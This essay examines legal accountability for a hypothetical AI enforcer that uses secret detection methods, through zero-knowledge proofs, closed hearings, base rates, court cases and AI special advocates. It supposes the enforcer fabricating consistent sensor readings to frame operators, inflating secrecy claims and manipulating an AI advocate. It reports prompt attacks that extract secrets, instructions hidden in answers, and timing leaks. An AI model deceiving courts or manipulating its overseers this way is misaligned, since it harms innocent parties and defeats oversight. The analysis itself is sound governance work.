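### Proving that a score crossed a secret threshold

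A guardian AI could do something similar with numbers. If the operator's load scored 692 and the secret threshold was 650, the AI could prove that the score reached the threshold without revealing either number.

It can use a kind of commitment that allows arithmetic on sealed numbers, which Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022), in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, explain for lawyers. The commitment to a number m has the form

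C(m, r) = g<sup>m</sup> × h<sup>r</sup>

Here g and h are public numbers, r is random, and everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the hidden numbers, and dividing one by the other gives a commitment to their difference.

1. The enforcer publishes commitments to the score and the threshold. Anyone can divide the first by the second to get a commitment to the difference, which is 42.
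2. The enforcer writes 42 in binary as 0000101010 and publishes a separate commitment to each of the ten digits.
3. It proves that each hidden digit is either 0 or 1, using a short protocol based on random challenges like the inspector's choice of detectors.
4. Anyone can combine the ten commitments and check that they add up to the same hidden difference.

If the score had been below the threshold, the difference would have been negative. In this kind of arithmetic, a negative number becomes a very large positive one that doesn't fit into ten binary digits, so the enforcer couldn't have completed the proof. The operator learns that its score reached the threshold, and nothing more about either number.

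The same approach works for a whole program, because a computer can break any program into simple steps of this kind. Kroll and colleagues describe a system that makes separate commitments to the decision rule, the data in a particular case, and the result. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that applying the sealed rule to the sealed data gives the sealed result.

Bamberger and colleagues combine such proofs with outside testing. In their example, a public board sets the standards for the secret software that selects taxpayers for audit. Each audit comes with a proof that software that had passed the tests made the selection. A guardian AI's test panel could likewise digitally sign the detector it had tested, and the enforcer could prove that this exact version had flagged the northern site.

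Someone would have to decide how much the enforcer may change before it needs a new signature. Bamberger and colleagues describe DNA software used by New York City's medical examiner, whose staff apparently decided for themselves which changes needed new approval. A proof tied to an exact version would have taken that choice away from them, but it would also make honest mistakes slower to fix.

### Secret orders and sealed tips

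Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, built a working version for American surveillance orders, which courts often keep sealed for years. Judges, police and technology companies post commitments to a public list. The police can then prove that their request to a company names the same email account a judge approved, without revealing the account. The system would have caught a Brooklyn prosecutor who forged judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest, unless the prosecutor had also forged the court's entries.

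The police can also prove that a request matches one of up to 1,000 sealed orders without showing which one. A guardian AI could adapt this method to show the public that every prompted inspection matched a tip it had sealed beforehand, without revealing which tip led to which site. That would make parallel construction harder, although a judge would still have to open some tips to check whether the enforcer had obtained them lawfully.

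*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, by Goldwasser and Park, describes a similar system for courts that apply secret law. The public can check that sealed records obey sealed rules, which could help catch officials who depart from them. A guardian AI would need sealed rules only for its detector, since it should publish the rule about declaring training runs.

### What the proofs cost

Proofs of simple statements already take little time and storage. Frankle and colleagues ran their system on a single computer with 16 processor cores. Each proof took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to produce, filled 287 bytes, and took at most about a third of a second to check. The software also needed a one-off set-up of up to a few minutes for each type of statement.

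Anyone who keeps the random numbers used in that set-up can produce convincing proofs of false statements, and an enforcer that ran the set-up alone could do this. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several institutions run it together, which is safe as long as one of them is honest and destroys its share. Some newer proof systems don't need a secret set-up.

Proofs about neural networks take more computation, because a single answer can involve billions of calculations. In 2024, zkLLM proved a full pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. In 2025, zkPyTorch's developers reported that their system took about 150 seconds to prove each token (a word or part of a word) produced by a model with 8 billion parameters. At that speed, proving a 500-token answer would take about 21 hours, while the model could write it in seconds.

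A detector that reads power measurements could be much smaller than a language model. zkPyTorch took about 2.2 seconds to prove one result from VGG-16, an image classifier. If the enforcer's detector were of similar size, one machine could prove the results for all 100,000 loads checked in a month in about 61 hours. The enforcer would probably need proofs only for the few loads that led to a penalty. So computing time would be a serious obstacle only if the enforcer based its accusations on the output of a very large model.

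Even then, a judge with security clearance may not need a zero-knowledge proof, because the judge can open the commitments and have an independent technician run the detector on the sealed readings. This would cost far less and give the judge the same assurance that the enforcer followed its rule. The proof is worth the expense mainly when the enforcer must convince someone who can't see the rule, such as the operator, the public, or a rival state that trusts no foreign judge.

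### A perfect proof of the wrong thing

Suppose the power sensor is connected to the building next door. The enforcer sealed its rule in January and its readings in March, and it proves that the rule classifies those readings as a training run. The proof is mathematically correct even though the operator is innocent, because the readings came from the other building.

A proof about sealed data can't show that the data are genuine. Bamberger and colleagues warn that a proof run on false data is meaningless for the legal question, whether the data are false by mistake or through deliberate cheating. Frankle and colleagues accept that technology alone can't make an official log match what happened. A guardian AI trying to frame an operator could invent a month of readings, seal them on time and produce valid proofs about them.

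Better hardware helps with part of this. A sensor could sign each reading with a secret key locked inside the device, so that nobody could easily change the readings later. But the signature wouldn't show whether the sensor was on the right cable. To check that, somebody has to trace the cable on site or compare the readings with the electricity company's meter.

Kroll and colleagues also distinguish between applying a rule consistently and having a good rule, and a proof of the first does not establish the second. If a detector misclassified every large weather model as a training run, the enforcer could still prove that it had treated all weather forecasters alike. Only testing the detector on realistic weather models would expose the problem.

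The proof also gives the operator very little to argue with, because the operator learns that its score reached a threshold but not what the score measured or why a forecast might have produced it. Even a gist that named only the site and the month would help more. If an enforcer offered a proof in place of a gist, the operator could check that the score was calculated correctly but couldn't answer the accusation.

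## Closed procedures when the enforcer is an AI

If an operator receives only a proof that its score crossed a threshold, it needs somebody to find out what the score measured. In a British closed hearing, the special advocate can ask an official. This works if the official understands the method and the judge can tell whether revealing it would do as much harm as the government claims. It also helps if somebody outside the agency has records that could contradict the official. Each of these has sometimes been missing with human agencies, and would probably be missing more often with an AI enforcer.

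### Methods that nobody can explain

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, separates two reasons why people may be unable to follow an AI's reasoning. The reasoning is opaque if people can't inspect it, because they lack the tools or the owner won't let them. It is incomprehensible if they couldn't follow it even with full access. Rost's example of opacity is COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult it in sentencing, although its developer kept the workings secret. The program was a simple statistical model, so the obstacle to understanding it was the developer's secrecy.

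A closed hearing lets the judge and the special advocate see evidence that is hidden from the appellant, but it doesn't help them understand that evidence. Suppose the power detector weighs 40,000 features of each load, most of which the AI chose. Even if the enforcer handed over the whole design, the special advocate would be little better off than the appellant. The enforcer could also supply an explanation in plain English, but the advocate couldn't check whether it left out whatever had determined the result.

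A detection method that no person can follow may still need protection, because a well-equipped violator would give the design to its own AI and ask how to evade it. Releasing the file could therefore be dangerous even if the defence lawyer can't use it.

In Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026), the law professor Brandon Garrett argues that governments should use "glass box" models, which show the factors they use and the weight each one carries. He says research has found that these models perform as well as black boxes. Matching that performance may be easier with a 20-field form than with raw sensor readings. But where a glass box would work, an enforcer has no good excuse for using a detector that the court can't read. The model wouldn't have to be made public, because the enforcer could show the factors and weights only to the judge and the special advocate.

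### Testing a forecast of harm

Judges usually accept a government agency's estimate of how much harm disclosure would do, partly because the agency knows more than they do. With a human agency, they can also guard against a bad estimate by questioning the analyst who wrote it or punishing an official who turns out to have lied.

Rost argues that the checks on an institution stop being independent of one another when it is far more capable than its overseers. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governors and replace them. Each of these checks depends on somebody outside the bank being able to judge its performance. If nobody can, they all weaken together.

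A judge would struggle to assess an AI enforcer's claim of secrecy. Suppose the enforcer tells the judge that admitting it measures electricity would cut its detection rate from 40% to 15%. The judge can't follow the model behind the forecast. If the judge asks more questions, the enforcer gives fluent answers that the judge can't assess either, and nobody can punish a false forecast without first discovering that it was false. The mosaic effect makes this worse, because a very capable AI could probably explain how almost any detail might reveal the secret, and it might be right.

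Rost's argument is about an AI far more capable than any human institution, and a first guardian AI might not be that capable. Testing a forecast can also be much easier than making one. A court could hire 20 teams to hide training runs at test sites, give ten of them the proposed gist, and have each team make 20 attempts. If the detector caught 80 of the uninformed teams' 200 runs and 76 of the informed teams' 200, the forecast of 15% would look badly wrong.

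This experiment is an inference from the blind tests of detectors described earlier, and Rost doesn't propose it. It would work only if the teams' tools were about as good as those of real violators. The enforcer also mustn't know which teams received the gist, because it could win its argument by letting those teams escape. Running the experiment for every appeal would cost too much, but a court could run it once for each kind of disclosure, such as naming the type of sensor.

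### Records that only the enforcer holds

MI5's false account of Agent X collapsed because a journalist had recorded a telephone call. If an AI ran the sensors, stored and analysed the readings, and wrote the report, there might be no independent record to contradict it. Human cover-ups also tend to contain contradictions because several people have to remember the same story, whereas a capable AI could produce a month of false readings that were entirely consistent with one another.

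The enforcer could invent readings even if they were sealed, so the court needs records that the enforcer never controlled, such as the electricity company's meter data and the operator's own logs. The system's designers could also make each sensor send its raw output to the enforcer and an independent archive at the same time. That would make it much harder to pass off invented readings as real.

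### What a flag proves

Traditional intelligence cases usually start with information about a particular person, but a guardian AI would probably start by screening everybody. This changes how much weight an accusation deserves.

Suppose the AI enforcer monitors 10 million sites, 100 of which are breaking the rule. Its detector catches 99% of violators and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent sites.

Correct flags: 100 × 0.99 = 99

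Wrong flags: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about 1% of the flagged operators have done anything wrong (99 out of roughly 10,100). A judge who heard that the detector was "99% accurate" could easily believe that almost all of them had. The real error rates may also be higher than these. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell what chips are doing from their power use if a state was trying to hide it.

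To make 99% of the flags correct, the enforcer would have to cut its false alarms to about one in 10 million innocent sites. Confirming a rate that low in a blind test would take about 30 million innocent loads with no false alarms. A second detector is a more practical remedy. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about 98 violators and ten innocent operators would remain after both checks. But if both detectors used the same miswired sensor, the second would repeat the first one's errors.

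Screening on this scale would also overwhelm closed hearings. If every flagged operator appealed and each appeal took a special advocate five days, the work would keep about 230 advocates busy for a year. Britain needed only 33 special advocates for all the cases under its 2013 Act up to 2021. Independent confirmation would remove most of the wrong flags before anyone had to appeal, so the enforcer should never punish on a flag alone.

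An innocent operator's best argument may be statistical, but the operator can't make that argument without knowing how the enforcer picked it out. A gist should therefore include the fact that the accusation began with an automated screen, the number of sites screened, and the detector's error rate. None of this identifies the sensor. This recommendation is an inference from the arithmetic, but courts have begun to require similar information about facial recognition.

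### Thirteen items about a face

The day after Thanksgiving in 2019, a man with a handgun took $8,950 from a shop in West New York, New Jersey. A state analyst ran a still from the security footage through facial recognition software and found no match. Detectives then sent the raw footage to the New York City police, whose search identified Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two shop employees picked his photograph from a set of six.

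In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), the Appellate Division of the state's Superior Court ordered prosecutors to hand over information about the software search, even though they planned to rely on the two witnesses instead. Arteaga's lawyers had asked for 13 items and received two, and the court ordered prosecutors to provide the other eleven. It reasoned that if the software had picked the wrong man, the set of pictures wouldn't have included the real robber, so the witnesses couldn't have chosen him. The court allowed the trial court to inspect the material privately or restrict who could see it.

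The 13 items apply quite well to the data-centre case. The table's last column is a suggestion, since New Jersey's courts were not considering secret sensors.

| What Arteaga's lawyers requested | The equivalent in the data-centre case | Who could see it without exposing the method |
|---|---|---|
| The software's name, maker and version | The detector's version and when the enforcer adopted it | The operator |
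| The source code and the facial features it measures | The detector's code and the features of the load it measures | The judge, the special advocate and a court expert |
| Error rates, and whether they come from tests or real use | The false alarm rate for weather models | The operator |
| The original photograph and every edited copy | The raw readings and every cleaned-up version | The judge, the special advocate and a court expert |
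| The ranked list of possible matches, with scores | Other sites or kinds of computing that fit the readings | The operator could learn how many there were |
| The size and upkeep of the photograph database | The recordings with which the enforcer compared the load | The operator, in outline |
| The analyst's notes and qualifications | Whether a person reviewed the flag and what that person concluded | The operator, after the judge removes references to the sensor |

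The edited copies matter because an analyst can brighten a photograph or even change the facial expression in it before the search. An enforcer could similarly filter out the parts of a power reading that don't look like training.

Winning the ruling did Arteaga little good. According to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024), prosecutors replied that they couldn't supply the details, largely because police in another state had made the match. Arteaga had by then spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, and pleaded guilty to get home to his children. An enforcer that used a foreign government's sensor could give the same reply. A court could prevent this by setting a deadline for disclosure and, if the enforcer missed it, excluding the match and any evidence that came from following it up.

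The state's highest court later narrowed this rule in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), a murder case. The court rejected a fixed list of 13 items but said that a fair trial will usually require at least basic information about the tool and its use. One search had ranked Miles eighth out of ten possible matches. A biometrics expert told the court that police may set a low threshold to ensure a full list of matches, so appearing on it may mean very little.

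The prosecution must show a good reason for keeping the source code secret before a defendant has to show a particular need for it. Miles's lawyer admitted that he didn't know whether the code would help. The data-centre operator would be in a worse position, because it can't explain why it needs the design of a sensor it has never heard of. A special advocate who has read the closed file could explain the need on the operator's behalf.

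### A refused telephone contract

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a bad risk. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it refused to explain fully, citing trade secrets, and the information it did give suggested that her credit was very good.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the dispute in February 2025. According to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person it assessed can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because few people could understand it. If the agency believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory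 authority, which weighs the two sides' interests. A national law can't settle the matter in advance by always protecting trade secrets.

This is better for the customer than the British national security rule, which allows no such weighing. A guardian AI's court could adopt the European approach for detection methods. The data-centre operator couldn't rely on the European law itself, because it protects people's personal data, not companies, and lets governments make exceptions for national security.

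The court suggested that an agency could tell customers how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual does little harm when the customer can improve her score only by paying her debts, but an operator could use one to learn how much to disguise a training run. The enforcer should therefore give counterfactuals to the special advocate instead.

Sending the secret to a judge also assumes that the judge can understand it. That is reasonable for a credit score built from age, address and sex, but not for a detector with 40,000 features.

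### An AI special advocate

A special advocate who has read the closed file can't forget it, so the government restricts what the advocate may say to the appellant. Economists call a similar problem Arrow's information paradox, in which a buyer wants to inspect an idea before paying for it but has no need to pay after seeing it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) imagines a pill that makes buyers forget an idea they decide not to buy. No such pill exists for people, but a court can erase a computer program that has read the closed file.

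*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an inventor and an investor each send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't look inside. The agents examine the invention and bargain. If they agree, the system releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If they don't, it deletes the whole session.

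*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) suggests using an AI model as a trusted third party. The parties agree beforehand on the model, its instructions and the answers it may give, and the model keeps no memory of what it reads. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customers' data unsafely. The model reads the company's code and database, and can answer only "YES" or "NO". Scher and Thiergart likewise think an AI system trusted by both sides could check complicated claims without revealing secrets, but only if the technology develops favourably.

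None of these proposals is about secret evidence in court. Applying them to a special advocate is an inference, and the procedure might work like this:

1. The court, the enforcer and the operator agree on a model that the enforcer didn't make, and each checks that the sealed computer is running it.
2. The operator loads its records, including job logs, wiring plans, repair invoices and staff messages. The enforcer loads the closed file.
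3. The AI advocate compares the two and looks for innocent explanations.
4. If it needs a fact that isn't in the records, it questions the operator through a filter that checks each question for secrets.
5. It argues the operator's case before the judge in the closed hearing.
6. The court keeps a sealed transcript and deletes the advocate.

The second step would help the most. The advocate would have the wiring plan and the power readings together for the first time, and could discover the shared cable without asking anyone. A human advocate could also receive the operator's records before opening the closed file, but probably couldn't read two million staff messages. An AI advocate could also supply some of the engineering and statistical knowledge that human advocates struggle to find. If the case involved files from five governments, each government could examine the same model, whereas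 a human advocate would need five security clearances.

Even the order in which the AI reads the operator's files could reveal something, for example if the operator saw it open the wiring plan first. Duddu and He (2026) solve this in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* by making the model read every record in the same order for every question. They built and tested what they describe as the first working system of this kind.

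### Leaks through questions

Duddu and He also measured how often such a system reveals secrets it should protect. They gave three fairly small language models documents containing secrets, then used two known techniques for writing prompts that trick a model into revealing them. Without protection, two of the models leaked secrets in every test and the third in 59% of tests. The researchers then trained the models to resist and added a second model to check and rewrite their answers. After that, between 1% and 3% of the attacks still worked, rising to between 2% and 5% when the questions asked a model to describe or spell out a secret indirectly.

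If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker who tried 50 times would still have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97<sup>50</sup>). In the court procedure above, the operator answers the AI's questions and could hide instructions to the AI in those answers or among its two million messages.

The true leak rate may also be higher than the measured rate. Duddu and He used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to check the answers and to grade them for indirect leaks, so a leak that got past the checker might also have got past the grader. They had also marked the secrets beforehand, and most were particular names and places. In the data-centre case, the question "Do you share a cable with the building next door?" reveals the method without containing a secret word.

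The AI could disguise its interest with a long list of standard questions, as a human advocate could. It would have to follow up equally hard on every subject, since a run of extra questions about cables would stand out. This would waste many hours of the operator's time but take the AI advocate very little effort.

An AI's response time can also reveal secrets. In one of Duddu and He's tests, an ordinary response took about 11 seconds and one that needed rewriting took about 40. An operator who timed the responses could tell which of its own answers had led the AI close to something sensitive, unless the system made every exchange take equally long.

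### Manipulation and shared blind spots

The enforcer could also manipulate the AI advocate. It writes the closed file, and could word it so that the advocate overlooks a weakness. If it had an exact copy of the advocate, which no government can have of a human barrister, it could rehearse the hearing a million times and choose the version of the evidence that most often made the advocate give up.

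Keeping the model secret would make it harder for the enforcer to word its evidence to fool the model. But Shumailov and colleagues point out that the parties can fully verify what a sealed computer is running only if the model and its software are open. They also warn that an open model lets attackers prepare in advance. A court could keep several open models ready and pick one at random after the enforcer had filed its evidence. The enforcer would then need wording that fooled all of them.

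An AI advocate also can't inspect the computer it runs on, so it has to trust evidence that the computer is secure. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) studies how AI agents respond to such evidence in the kind of negotiation that Stephenson and colleagues describe. An enforcer might try to fake the evidence, for instance to convince the advocate that the channel to the operator is unsafe, so that the advocate doesn't ask any questions.

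The advocate may also make the same mistakes as the enforcer. Suppose the enforcer misreads 10 in every 1,000 weather models as training runs. An advocate that overlooked a tenth of those errors would leave one innocent operator in 1,000 without a defence, but an advocate trained in much the same way as the enforcer might overlook nine tenths of them and leave nine operators without a defence. Duddu and He chose a checking model from a different company than the models it supervised, to avoid bias. This is sensible but may not be enough, because AI companies train their models on much of the same text.

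Rost sees some promise in having several powerful AIs with different goals check one another, and thinks this could change the analysis. A court could measure how different the AIs really are by planting errors in 50 old closed files and comparing which errors each AI finds.

Deleting the advocate also has a drawback, because it would prevent the advocate from noticing a contradiction between two cases, as the special advocate in the passport cases did. Sealed transcripts would preserve some of what each advocate learned, and a separate AI could search them all for contradictions.

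Until somebody has tested these systems in realistic hearings, a court would probably do better to keep a human special advocate in charge. The AI could read the operator's records and suggest questions, and the advocate could decide which of its points to argue. The advocate still could not speak freely to the operator, but would know far more about the operator's side of the case.

### Secrets with an expiry date

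An enforcer has little reason not to overstate how long a method must stay secret. The court could therefore give each secret an expiry date, after which the enforcer must publish it or persuade a judge to extend the protection. American rules automatically declassify most historically valuable records after 25 years, with exemptions for information such as informers' identities. Applying this idea to an AI enforcer's sensors is an inference, and the secrecy periods could be much shorter than 25 years.

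Suppose the enforcer replaces its power detector every 18 months. After two years, keeping the old design secret would protect very little, unless the new detector worked in nearly the same way. The enforcer could then give the readings from March to the operator, whose engineers could check them for mistakes. If they found one, the operator could reopen the case and claim compensation.

Expiry would also let the court check the enforcer's forecasts. If the enforcer had predicted that disclosure would cut detection to 15%, and detection barely changed when the secret came out, judges would have reason to doubt its next prediction. The comparison would be imperfect, because an old method matters less to detection than a current one. It would also come too late for an operator that had already gone bankrupt, so expiry can't replace a proper hearing.

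### Keeping the methods in human hands

If only the enforcer knows how its detector works, a judge who wants to examine it has to ask the enforcer. Human custodians could instead hold a complete copy of every detection method and the software needed to run it, and open it on the court's order. The court could enforce this by refusing to uphold any penalty based on a method the enforcer hadn't deposited beforehand.

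Custody would be useful even if nobody understood the detector, because a technician could still test it on recordings of ordinary weather simulations.

The custodians might sell the secret, or a spy might steal it from them. To reduce this risk, the court could split the secret so that several custodians had to combine their shares to read it. Stephenson and colleagues analyse a similar arrangement for companies that supply secure hardware. Let k be the number of custodians needed, p the chance of catching each one who cheats, and C the penalty each pays if anyone is caught. The chance that nobody is caught is

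q = (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If they sell a secret worth V and share the money equally, each gains V/k when nobody is caught and loses C otherwise. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

V ≤ k × C × (1 − q) / q

If the penalty is $10 million and each cheat has an even chance of being caught, one custodian can safely hold a secret worth up to $10 million. Three custodians can safely hold a secret worth up to $210 million, because the chance that all three escape detection is one in eight.

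This assumes that catching one custodian doesn't depend on catching another. If all three kept their shares in the same model of safe, a thief who learned to open one without leaving a trace could open them all. A government might also value the secret at far more than $210 million. If the rules required every share, a single custodian who lost theirs or refused to cooperate could keep the method from the judge forever. It would be safer to appoint five custodians and require any three shares.

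### Would a more capable enforcer need secrecy?

A very capable enforcer might not need most of its secrets. It could find open evidence that a human investigator would miss, or develop so many methods that losing one hardly mattered. Suppose it has five independent methods, each of which catches 30% of violators. Together they catch 83% (1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>). If it reveals one in court and that method stops working, the other four still catch 76%. The operator in the deterrence example complies as long as the chance of detection stays above 20%, so the enforcer would lose very little by disclosing the method.

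But the violators would have AI too, so the outcome depends on how much more capable the enforcer is than the people trying to evade it. If a rival state's AI could defeat each method within a week of seeing it, the enforcer would lose a method with every disclosure, and after four cases it would be down to 30%.

Some cases could also become harder to prove openly as the AI enforcer becomes more capable. It might infer a training run from thousands of faint clues, such as small changes in chip prices, staff travel and river temperature. Each clue would mean almost nothing by itself, so there might be no single document to show the operator. The secret would be the combination of clues. The enforcer could still use its conclusion to decide where to send inspectors.

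When an enforcer asks to keep a detection method secret, the judge should ask what its other methods would catch if that one were disclosed. The case for secrecy is weak if the enforcer has many good alternatives and stronger if it depends on a single fragile sensor. But an enforcer that depends on one such sensor is also less capable than its operators may have been led to believe, and the judge has more reason to have the sensor tested.
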